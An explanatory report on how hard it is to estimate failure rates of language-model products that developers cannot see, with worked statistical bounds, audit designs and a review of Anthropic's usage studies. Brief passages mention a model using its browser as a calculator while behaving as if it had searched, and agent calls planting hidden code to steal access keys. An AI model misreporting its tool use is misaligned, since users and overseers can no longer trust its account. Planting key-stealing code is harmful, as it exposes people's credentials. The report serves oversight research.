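# Language model deployments that developers cannot observe, and who can estimate how often they fail

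## How a model reaches people its developer never sees

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to reply to text with text. A few companies train the most capable ones, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI and Google. Many people use these models in the companies' own chat apps. Many others use them through products that other businesses build, such as a bank's help page or a hospital's note-taking software. Those businesses write the instructions that steer the model and choose the documents it draws on, and the company that trained the model may never see any of the conversations. That makes it hard to find out how often these products fail, and it is not obvious who could estimate it.

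The developer trains a model and offers it to others. The operator, a business or public body, builds a product on that model, and the end user uses the product. Sometimes the operator gets the model through a cloud host, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that runs the developer's model on its own computers and sells access to it. Laws and contracts use other names for these parties, such as provider, deployer and customer. One company can fill several of these roles. Google is both a developer and a cloud host, and Anthropic develops models and operates its own apps.

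### One request, step by step

A hypothetical pharmacy chain offers a medicine assistant in its app. A customer types, "Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" She already takes a blood pressure tablet and a diuretic tablet, which makes the body shed water. Taking ibuprofen with both can injure the kidneys, so a good answer steers her to a pharmacist or a different painkiller.

Her question contains none of this information, so the chain's software has to supply it. Before sending the question to the model, the software adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions to discuss only medicines, use plain language, and send anyone who is pregnant to a pharmacist. In the next step, called retrieval, the software searches the chain's collection of patient leaflets and adds the passages on ibuprofen to the request, which may now run to several pages, including the seven words the customer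 wrote. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, describes its own version of retrieval similarly. Its service fetches relevant data from a source that Microsoft's customer has connected and adds it to the prompt, and the model works from the enlarged prompt.

The request also lists tools, which are functions in the chain's software that the model can call. One looks up a customer's prescriptions, and another orders a refill. The model first calls the prescription lookup instead of answering. The chain's software runs the lookup, adds the result to the bundle and sends everything to the model again. The text now includes the two tablets, and the model writes its warning. Answering this one question has taken two requests, and ordering a refill would take more.

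The pharmacy chain fine-tuned the model before any of its customers used it. The chain collected a few thousand questions with answers its pharmacists had written, and trained the model further on them so that it would reply in the house style. The pharmacy's customers therefore talk to a different model from the one the developer tested. On Microsoft's service, only the Microsoft customer whose data was used to fine-tune a model can use that model.

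Each of these additions can go wrong by itself. The system prompt may cover pregnancy but omit kidney trouble. The search may return the leaflet for ibuprofen gel instead of the tablets. The prescription record may lack the diuretic because the customer collects it from another pharmacy. Training on the pharmacists' brisk answers may have taught the model to drop warnings. In the first three cases, the developer's model could be as good as its tests indicated and the customer would still get a bad answer.

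### Five routes to a model

How the chain gets its model determines who could notice that bad answer. The shortest route is the developer's own app, which has no separate operator and lets the developer follow a conversation from start to finish. The chain wants its own product, so it might use the developer's API, the interface through which its software sends requests directly to the developer's computers.

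It might also go through a cloud host, where two different arrangements have confusingly similar names. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the services on which Anthropic is the "data processor", the legal term for the company that handles data on a customer's behalf. These are its own API, Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon's cloud business), an Anthropic-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud, and Claude in Microsoft Foundry. The host is the data processor on Amazon Bedrock and on a Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud.

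A pharmacy with a single AWS account can reach Claude through Claude Platform on AWS or through Bedrock. With Claude Platform on AWS, AWS handles login and billing, while Anthropic processes the data outside AWS. With Bedrock, AWS keeps the data on its own infrastructure and does not share it with Anthropic. Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models, and it states that prompts, answers and training data from those models are not available to OpenAI. The customer with the sore back cannot tell which of these routes her pharmacy chose.

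The choice also depends on customers' needs. AWS recommends Bedrock to customers with strict requirements about which region their data stays in. Health businesses probably have such requirements more often than game makers do. If so, the traffic a developer never receives differs in kind from the traffic it sees, and collecting more of the traffic it sees will not make up for the difference.

In the remaining route, the pharmacy chain downloads the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and runs the model on its own machines, without involving the developer or a host. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that the developer then has no central point from which to observe how people use, adapt or pass on the model. The developer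 also cannot recall the model, and a fix reaches the chain only if the chain chooses to install it.

Outsiders have little information about how much traffic takes each route. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and usage after release was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

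### Four ways in which traffic is hidden

Suppose the assistant got it wrong and replied, "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with food." What could the developer find out about that reply?

If the chain uses Bedrock or its own servers, the developer never receives the text, but someone else may still hold a copy. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps nothing from requests to one Claude model, Opus 4.8, but keeps requests to the stronger Claude Fable models for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them. AWS does this because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to those models, though Anthropic does not receive the text.

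A developer can also process an exchange without storing it. Under zero data retention, Anthropic does not keep prompts or answers after it returns the answer, except for flagged content and legal holds. (Its strongest models normally require 30 days of storage instead.) The pharmacy's question and the bad reply pass through Anthropic's machines, and software could check them as they do. But if the customer falls ill and the chain complains three weeks later, Anthropic no longer has a copy to review. Researchers also cannot go back to earlier traffic to answer a question they think of later.

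Developers also store some traffic that they may not freely study. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. A tool call is a single use of a tool by a model, such as the prescription lookup. Claude sorted the calls by risk and by human involvement, and Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying data by hand, for privacy reasons. The system also left out any group of similar actions that came from too few customers. Had the pharmacy's calls been in that sample, nobody could have compared fifty of its replies with the leaflets to count the errors. If only a handful of chains run such assistants, the published results would not have shown that they exist.

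Even a developer that has the reply, has kept it and has permission to read it may lack the context and the outcome needed to judge whether the reply was a failure. The reply looks defensible given the one blood pressure tablet recorded in the request, but the record omits a diuretic that is in another pharmacy's files. The developer may also not know whether a pharmacist reads every answer before the app displays it, or whether the "customer" is an employee testing the product. If she is a real customer and returns the next morning with a new complaint, that is a new conversation, and Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session. The company ran into the same limits in its own study. It could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, and it suspects that many apparent data thefts in the sample were security tests.

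Missing context is the hardest of these obstacles to remove, because changing a storage rule does not supply it. With a longer retention period, the developer could reread the reply about ibuprofen, but it still would not learn what happened to the customer's kidneys. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and on 87 papers. It reports, among other difficulties, that developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information, and that correct answers to check a system's output against often arrive late, are expensive or do not exist. Participants also repeatedly asked who is supposed to do the monitoring, and the workshops did not settle the question.

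### What a failure rate counts

A failure rate is the number of observed units in which a stated kind of error or harm occurred, divided by the total number of units observed over the same period. Both numbers need to be clearly defined. For the pharmacy, suppose a failure is a reply that omits a leaflet warning relevant to the customer's medicines. Counting kidney injuries instead would give a far smaller number, perhaps zero. Suppose also that in one month the assistant gives 100 replies that omit such a warning, to 80 different customers.

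| Unit | Units with a failure | All units | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the model | 100 | 200,000 | 0.05% |
| Task (one question, from start to finish) | 100 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| User | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Deployment (the assistant as a whole) | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All four rates are correct for the same month. The rate per request is sixteen times lower than the rate per user. Customers asked five questions on average and each question took four requests, so the rate per request would be twenty times lower if no customer had received more than one bad reply. Some did, and they count only once in the rate per user. A rate per deployment is not very informative for one pharmacy, but across several hundred operators it would show how widespread the problem is.

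The unit matters even more when someone pools different products. Suppose a programming assistant handles as many tasks as the pharmacy, but needs 200 requests per task instead of 4 and fails in 0.02% of tasks instead of 0.2%. A researcher who samples tasks at random from both products finds a failure rate of 0.11%. A colleague who samples requests at random, and checks whether the task behind each one failed, draws from the pharmacy only 4 times in 204. The colleague's result is (4 × 0.2% + 200 × 0.02%) ÷ 204, or about 0.024%, which is less than a quarter of the researcher's figure and close to the programming assistant's own rate.

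Anthropic warns that its study of agents sampled individual tool calls, so deployments that make long runs of calls count for more than those that finish quickly. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, but its share of deployments or of people affected may be different.

### Misuse and ordinary failure

The ibuprofen story describes an ordinary failure, in which the reply is wrong even though everyone is honest. The chain wants its customers well, and the customer wants to know about a painkiller. It would be misuse if a user tried to trick the assistant into revealing a neighbour's prescriptions, or if an operator set up a sham pharmacy that used the same model to sell counterfeit pills.

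Others make a similar distinction. Tse and colleagues list misuse risks separately from accident risks, which include further training on harmless data that unintentionally weakens a model's safeguards. Rao and colleagues distinguish monitoring whether a system still works as intended from monitoring for attacks and misuse.

The distinction matters in practice because the checks that hosts run on their traffic mostly look for misuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for activity that violates AWS's terms or a developer's, and makes the operator responsible for what end users put in and what the model generates. Microsoft likewise looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of its code of conduct. An answer like "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with food" breaches nobody's terms even if it leaves out a warning the user needed, so a host could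 review every flagged request and learn almost nothing about missing warnings.

Counts of misuse and counts of ordinary failure are also inaccurate for different reasons. People who misuse a model have a motive to hide it, and they can move to downloaded weights, where the developer can no longer detect patterns of abuse. A low count may therefore reflect little misuse or good concealment. The pharmacy has less reason to disguise its traffic, although participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe complained that organisations have few incentives to report incidents. The pharmacy's bad replies go uncounted mainly because nobody checks them against the customer's full list of medicines.

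## A worked calculation of a failure rate when part of the traffic is hidden

Suppose the developer of the pharmacy's model wants to know how often the model leaves out a medicine warning that a customer needed, across all the requests it answers, including those the developer never sees. The developer picks 300,000 requests at random from the traffic it can see, pays pharmacists to check every reply, and finds no failures. These figures are made up, but the same reasoning applies to other figures. The failure rate here is per request, and a task that takes an agent many steps can fail more often than any single request in it.

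### No failures in the visible sample

A clean sample does not show that the failure rate is zero. Call the true rate in visible traffic v. One randomly chosen request avoids failure with probability 1 − v, and n of them all avoid it with probability (1 − v)^n. If v were 1 in a million, 300,000 requests would come out clean about 74% of the time, so the company cannot exclude that rate. If v were 1 in 10,000, the chance of a clean sample would be less than one in a trillion. By convention, statisticians draw the line at 5%. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only one time in twenty:

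(1 − v)^n = 0.05, which gives v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n, or 1 in 100,000 for 300,000 requests. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends such a rule of thumb to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death. The bound holds with 95% confidence, so if a company repeated the whole exercise many times, it would get a bound below the true rate at most one time in twenty.

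That figure covers one kind of failure. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives a bound of −log(α)/n for one kind, where α is the accepted chance of being wrong, and log(M/α)/n for M kinds at once. With twenty kinds, the numerator rises from 3 to 6, and the bound doubles to 2 in 100,000.

Finding failures that nobody has thought of yet takes more conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour by the GPT-5.4 model. They assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, they could count on finding a new kind only if it occurred in at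 least 0.003% of conversations, which is nearly seven times 3/n.

Checkers also miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection was before reading much into a report of zero events. If the pharmacists catch only half of the failures, the rate they can detect is v/2, and the bound on v doubles. Checking software needs the same correction, so someone has to measure what share of failures it misses. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to combine an automatic judge with a random selection of trusted checks while keeping a valid bound. In one test on coding-agent sessions, this cut the number of trusted checks from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions they had to go through from 3,045 to 8,943.

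### What a hidden share does to the bound

Now let a share u of all requests be hidden, and call the failure rate among them h. The overall rate p is then

p = (1 − u) × v + u × h

The visible sample contains no information about h. For problems of this form the economist Charles Manski recommends starting with no assumption at all about the missing part. As Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains, the unknown rate must lie somewhere between 0 and 1, and putting in those two extremes gives

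(1 − u) × v ≤ p ≤ (1 − u) × v + u

Economists call this partial identification because the data limit p to a range rather than a single value. The width of the range equals the hidden share, u. With u = 0.4 and v at its bound of 1 in 100,000, the upper end is 0.6 × 0.00001 + 0.4, or 0.400006. So a company that has checked 300,000 replies without finding a failure cannot exclude, on that evidence alone, that 40% of all requests fail. Checking another 300 million visible replies would remove most of the 0.000006 but would not reduce the 0.4.

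Of course nobody thinks the model fails in every hidden request. Customers would complain and operators would cancel their contracts. But that is evidence from outside the sample, and anyone who relies on it is making an assumption about h, which they can write down. Suppose hidden requests fail at most k times as often as visible ones. Then h is at most k × v, and

p ≤ (1 − u + k × u) × v

With k = 50 the bracket comes to 0.6 + 20, or 20.6, and the bound on p is about 2.1 in 10,000. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range. For the developer, the report would look like this:

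| Assumption about hidden traffic | Upper bound on p, per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|
| None | about 40,000 |
| Fails at most 1,000 times as often as visible traffic | about 400 |
| Fails at most 50 times as often | 21 |
| Fails at most 10 times as often | 4.6 |
| Fails no more often | 1 |

The bound in the row for k = 50 is almost 2,000 times lower than the bound in the top row, even though nobody has looked at any of the hidden requests.

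### What could justify a value of k

Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The bottom row of the table rests on an assumption close to what statisticians call "missing at random", under which hidden cases fail exactly as often as visible ones. Manski considers that assumption rarely credible unless a lottery decides which cases go missing, and here businesses choose for themselves whether to use a cloud host or zero data retention.

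Sometimes people know enough about the missing cases to defend a limit on the overall rate. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, had test results for only some people, just as a developer can observe only some traffic. They combined the results with assumptions about how common infection was among the untested and how accurate the tests were, and concluded that the true infection rate might be substantially higher than reported. Early in the pandemic, tests went mainly to people who seemed ill, so one could argue that the untested were infected less often than the tested. It is harder to say whether hidden traffic fails more or less often than visible traffic. A hospital's assistant gets more dangerous questions than a general chat app, but the hospital may also have tested it more carefully.

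A developer could try to learn about k by comparing parts of the traffic that it can see. The experiments of Williams and colleagues give some idea of what it would find. They cut off conversations with an older model after a user message, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviours. After the newer model's release, they compared these forecasts with how often it actually misbehaved. Forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average, and those from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, by a factor of 2.44.

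It would be odd to take this as support for a k of about 3, because both collections consist of chats, and Williams and colleagues left business (Enterprise) and API traffic out of the ChatGPT data.

They also found that the rate of extremist content in ChatGPT replies rose about 18-fold, from a very low level, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5. Operators do not all run the same version, so their failure rates may differ.

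No value of k works for some failures. A chat app without access to prescription records cannot misread them, so v is exactly zero for that kind of failure. Multiplying v by any k then gives zero, even though h could be large.

### Reweighting the visible traffic

The developer could try to make its visible sample resemble the hidden traffic instead of guessing k. Suppose questions about medicines make up 1% of visible requests and 30% of hidden ones. The developer counts each visible medicine question 30 times and scales the other requests down to the remaining 70%. In effect, it estimates h by multiplying the visible failure rate for each kind of request by that kind's share of hidden traffic and adding the results.

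Reweighting weakens the bound. Only 3,000 of the 300,000 checked requests are about medicines, so even if the sample contains no failures, the failure rate on those questions could be as high as 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Since they make up 30% of hidden traffic, h could be as high as 3 in 10,000. That is 30 times the bound for visible traffic, which matches the largest weight in the sample. The overall bound becomes 0.6 × 0.00001 + 0.4 × 0.0003, or about 1.3 in 10,000.

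This weighting works only if every kind of request in the hidden traffic also occurs in the visible sample, a condition statisticians call overlap. Suppose 2% of hidden requests include a prescription record and no visible request does. The developer then has no data to weight for those requests and must allow for the possibility that all of them fail. They make up 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.8%, of all traffic, so the overall bound rises from 1.3 in 10,000 to more than 80 in 10,000.

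The method of Li and colleagues also allows reweighting, but the tester must know how much more common each case is in the target traffic than in the sample, and that ratio must have an upper limit. A tester who designed the sample can meet the first requirement, but a developer would have to get the 30% in this example from someone else, perhaps a cloud host willing to publish a count of topics.

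Even with perfect overlap, a model can fail more often on the same text in one system than in another. To check for this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations it had already handled in ChatGPT, so only the technical set-up differed from the live product. That difference caused most of their largest forecasting errors. The worst was for what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. With a perfectly matched set-up, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

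OpenAI suspects that the main cause was a difference between its sampling pipeline and the live product's, which it could find and has since fixed because it runs both systems. A developer cannot do the same for a pharmacy whose system prompt, leaflets and fine-tuned model it does not have. Experiments comparing models with and without such additions show that they can change how a model behaves.

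### Why volume does not help

The visible traffic may run to hundreds of millions of requests, and it is tempting to think that so much data must make up for a few gaps. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for how far off such a sample is. Give each request a G of 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, and an R of 1 if it is in the sample and 0 if it is not. Let f be the share of all requests in the sample. The failure rate in the sample is the average of R × G divided by the average of R, which is f. Subtracting the true rate leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so

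sample rate − true rate = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and failing, and σ is the standard deviation of G, which equals √(p(1 − p)). The formula follows from algebra and holds for any sample, however it was collected. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero, at around 1 divided by the square root of the population size. Without random sampling, ρ can be much further from zero. Meng applied the formula to polling before the 2016 US presidential election and estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation that small, an estimate based on answers from 2.3 million people was about as accurate as one based on answers from 400 people chosen at random.

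Vaccination surveys had the same problem. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that a survey with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points compared with official US figures.

Suppose the developer checks every visible request, so that f = 0.6, and that visible requests fail at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and hidden ones 50 times as often. The true overall rate is then 20.6 per 100,000, but the developer's estimate is 1 per 100,000. Solving the formula for ρ gives about −0.017. Although small, this correlation is nearly as strong as it can be when failures are this rare. If every failure were hidden, ρ would still be only about −0.018. Checking all the visible traffic, even 600 million requests, would estimate the overall rate about as accurately as a random sample of 5,400 requests from all traffic.

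The developer could not calculate ρ from its own data, because every request it holds has an R of 1. Meng could estimate it for the election only because the votes were eventually counted. He also doubts that weighting can reduce ρ enough. Analysts rarely know each case's probability of entering the sample, and a small error in a tiny probability produces an enormous weight.

The formula also assumes that every recorded value is correct. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the work on vaccination surveys, objects that the formula ignores sources of survey error other than biased sampling. For a developer, one such source is a checker who marks bad replies as good.

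### A small random audit

Random selection solves the problem of ρ, and it does so even for small samples. Suppose the operators and hosts let an auditor check 3,000 requests chosen at random from all hidden traffic, with enough context to judge the replies, and the auditor finds no failures. There are now two bounds, one on v and one on h, and either could be wrong. If each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is no more than 5%. So the auditor sets each bound at 97.5%, which turns the 3 in 3/n into 3.69:

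v ≤ 3.69/300,000, or about 1.2 in 100,000

h ≤ 3.69/3,000, or about 1.2 in 1,000

p ≤ 0.6 × 0.0000123 + 0.4 × 0.00123, or about 5 in 10,000

An audit one hundredth the size of the visible sample lowered the bound from 40% to 0.05%. To get the same bound by assumption, the developer would have to persuade people that hidden traffic fails at most about 120 times as often as visible traffic. If the auditor had found one failure in the 3,000, the bound would be about 0.075%, still far below 40%.

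The method is conservative. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds of this kind makes the result increasingly pessimistic, and analyzing the two clean samples together gives a bound of 4 in 10,000 instead of 5. In either case, nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the hidden traffic. Doubling the audit to 6,000 requests would roughly halve the bound, while doubling the visible sample would lower it by less than 1%.

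### Sampling deployments as well as requests

The audit calculation treats the 3,000 requests as independent draws from all hidden traffic. No one has all that traffic in one place, so an auditor would probably have to go from operator to operator. If she picks 60 deployments at random and reads 50 requests in each, she still reads 3,000 requests, but her estimate of the failure rate is much less precise because failures cluster within deployments. A pharmacy whose search keeps returning the wrong leaflet will give the same bad answer all month, while another pharmacy has no trouble.

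Suppose all deployments are equally busy, 4% of them are faulty, and a faulty one fails in 5% of its requests. The hidden failure rate is 2 in 1,000. An auditor who sampled 3,000 independent requests would see no failures only about 0.25% of the time. If she instead sampled 50 requests from each of 60 deployments, she would see no failures about 10% of the time, mostly because none of the 60 was faulty.

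It is safest to apply the first formula of this section to deployments. If none of the 60 is faulty, the 95% bound on the share of faulty deployments is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. Reading more requests from each deployment does not lower this bound. If a faulty deployment might fail in every request, h could be that high too. At the 97.5% level the bound is 6%, and the overall bound on p is about 2.4%, almost fifty times the figure from 3,000 independent requests. If the auditor can show that no operator would tolerate a deployment that failed in more than 1 request in 20, the bound on p drops to about 0.13%, but this again relies on an assumption. Without it, she would need about 300 clean deployments to lower the 95% bound on the share of faulty ones to 1%.

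Sampling requests alone has a different weakness. Busy deployments dominate the sample, as the programming assistant did over the pharmacy, and a small deployment could fail constantly and never appear in it. An auditor who wants to know both how many requests fail and how many deployments are faulty has to sample deployments first and then requests within each, which requires a list of deployments. A cloud host at least knows who its customers are, but there is no list of deployments for models that operators download and run themselves.

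## What Anthropic's published usage studies include and leave out

To reweight its visible traffic, the pharmacy's developer needed to know how common questions about medicines are in the traffic it cannot see, but a developer can count topics only in visible traffic. Anthropic publishes such counts in the Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), published in September 2025, was the first edition to cover businesses' use of the API. It used one sample from Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat app, and another from the API. Later editions kept this design, with some changes.

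| Edition | App sample | API sample | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 million conversations, Free and Pro plans | 1 million transcripts | August 2025 |
| January 2026 | 1 million conversations, Free, Pro and Max plans | 1 million transcripts | November 13–20, 2025 |
| March 2026 | 1 million conversations | 1 million transcripts | February 5–12, 2026 |
| June 2026 | A slice of each day's conversations | A slice of each day's traffic | Spring 2026 |

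The app sample consists of whole conversations, while each API transcript is a single request and its answer, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. The main text of the June edition gives no total sample size. In mid-November, Anthropic's web page for the Index still listed June 26, 2026 as the date of its last update.

Claude labels the conversations through a tool called Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio). Claude reads each sampled conversation and answers a fixed list of questions, such as which task the user is working on. The tool tallies the answers and groups similar open-ended ones into clusters. As with the agents' tool calls, it drops very small clusters, and nobody at Anthropic reads the conversations. For the Index, Claude also matches each conversation to an entry in O\*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks that make up different jobs.

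### Which traffic gets into the API sample

Anthropic calls its API source "1P API", short for first-party, and in the June edition defines it as API traffic "routed directly through Anthropic". The sample therefore excludes a pharmacy that reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version Google manages. The definition is less clear about Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry, where the customer deals with a cloud company but Anthropic processes the data.

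Even direct traffic was only partly available for study. In September 2025, Appel and colleagues drew their API transcripts from a pool of customers who accounted for roughly half of direct traffic. They also drew their Claude.ai sample only from conversations that Anthropic had not flagged as possible safety violations, so anyone searching that sample for misuse could find only what Anthropic's filters had missed.

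The September and January samples also leave out staff who chat with Claude through an employer's Team or Enterprise plan. The app samples covered only individual plans, and the API samples don't include chat app use.

The API sample also includes traffic that does not come from operators' products. Anthropic (2026) reports in the March edition that Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, had grown to a large share of the sample by February 2026. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small requests, and each one gets its own label. A rise in the coding share of API traffic may therefore reflect use of Claude Code more than what banks and pharmacies are building.

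### How API use differs from app use

The Index sorts conversations into automation, where people hand Claude a task or let it run with occasional feedback, and augmentation, where they work through the task with Claude, learn from it or ask it to check their work. "Directive" use is the most hands-off kind of automation, with minimal back-and-forth. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) found large differences between its two sources:

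| Measure, November 2025 | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use in the ten commonest tasks | 32% | 24% |
| Automation | about 75% | 45% |
| Directive use | 64% | 32% |
| Use for work | 74% | 46% |
| Teaching and education tasks | 4% | 16% |
| Time a person would need without AI | 1.7 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Tasks that Claude judged successful | 49% | 67% |

The difference in units probably explains some of the contrast, since a single request and its answer leave little room for back-and-forth. But it is hard to see how it could explain why teaching's share of app use is four times as large.

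The automation gap matters for failures because it affects who sees the answer. Appel and colleagues, who found 77% automation on the API in August 2025, describe businesses supplying the context, Claude doing the task, and the output going straight to end users or into other software. A student who gets a strange explanation on Claude.ai can ask again, but when Claude files an invoice under the wrong heading in an automated process, there may be nobody present to question it.

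These figures also go out of date quickly. By February 2026, the ten most common tasks made up 33% of API traffic and 19% of Claude.ai use, so the gap had grown from 8 percentage points to 14 in three months. Anthropic also found that automation had fallen sharply in the API data. A developer that used November's shares to reweight its traffic in February would have gotten some weights wrong.

### Why the success rate is not a failure rate

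Anyone looking for failures will notice the last row of the table. If 49% of API tasks succeed, do the other 51% fail?

The pharmacy assistant shows why that does not follow. Its first request for the customer with the sore back ends with Claude calling the prescription lookup. That record contains a question about ibuprofen and no answer, so a labeller could reasonably mark it as unfinished. The next record contains the reply "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with food", which looks like a success unless the labeller knows about the missing diuretic. These labels would understate Claude's success in the first record and overstate it in the second. Anthropic suggests that Claude.ai's higher success rate may come from users' chances to clarify and correct.

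Anthropic tested the labels. For Claude.ai, it compared them with a researcher's ratings of a small set of transcripts from users who had permitted review by sending feedback. For the API, it used internal and synthetic data. Anthropic says the labels are right in direction but not exact, which is accurate enough for comparing coding with recipe requests but not for counting rare errors. If 1 API reply in 10,000 leaves out a needed medicine warning, a labeller might catch every one but wrongly flag 1% of the good replies. In a million records, it would flag 100 real failures and about 10,000 false ones, making the measured rate about a hundred times too high.

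The choice of labelling model also affects the results. When Appel and colleagues relabelled their Claude.ai data with Claude Sonnet 3.7 instead of Sonnet 4, the automated share fell from 49% to 45%. Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 for the January edition.

Privacy rules also hide rare events. In the September edition, a cluster of user requests had to contain at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts, which is 1 conversation in 2,000 in a sample of a million. A failure that occurred once in 10,000 conversations would have been too rare to form its own cluster, even if every instance had been labelled correctly.

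The studies may lose track of people for whom Claude often failed. In the March edition, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, and about 3 points more likely when it compared people doing the same tasks. That could mean people learn to use Claude better. Anthropic also notes that it does not observe people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude. If bad answers drove them away, the success rate among long-standing users is higher because those people are no longer counted.

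### Agents, studied one call at a time

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents comes closer to addressing harm, because Claude scored each action for risk. The study combined a sample of nearly a million API tool calls with data from Claude Code. Anthropic analyzed the API calls individually because it cannot reliably link them to one another, but it could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish because Claude Code is its own product.

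Whole sessions were much more informative. The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruptions are a rough record of ordinary failures that users noticed and acted on. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, but the record is still almost entirely about software.

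About 80% of the API calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic calls its figures for human involvement an upper bound, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones.

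Most actions scored low for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. The cluster with the highest average, at 6.0, was planting hidden code to steal access keys, though this may have been security testing. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4.

The 0.8% of calls that took irreversible actions comes to about 8,000 in the sample, while roughly 270,000 calls showed no sign of a person. These percentages therefore don't show whether people watched all of the irreversible actions, some of them or none. The 0.8% is also a share of calls, not tasks. If an agent needs 50 calls to finish a task, and irreversible actions fall at random among them, about a third of tasks will include at least one. These actions probably cluster in certain products, which would make the share of tasks lower, but data on single calls cannot show by how much. Nor is the 0.8% a failure rate, because an irreversible action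 can be correct, as most emails to customers presumably are.

### Outside researchers and Anthropic's data

Anthropic chose the questions in all these studies. In August 2026, it published the first results of a pilot in which outsiders chose the questions. The participants were a Stanford lab that studies how people work with AI, an Oxford lab interested in how people feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

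Each group got results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. The two universities' results covered Claude.ai, and METR's covered Claude Code. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) states that the pilot included no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers. METR's sample was further limited to consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. The first outsiders to run their own studies on this data therefore could not study any operator's product.

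Consumer traffic also includes high-stakes work, though. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude work that would affect others or be hard to undo. They were most likely to do so when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. A developer that checked only its chat app would still find some high-stakes mistakes.

The pilot also showed how hard it is to ask questions about conversations that nobody may read. The researchers first tested their questions on the public WildChat conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's real traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it strongly suspected the wording had misled the tool. It also warns that Claude, if asked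 to name a problem in every conversation, will find one, however small. Anthropic therefore advises against drawing conclusions about harm from any question that lacks an option such as "nothing notable".

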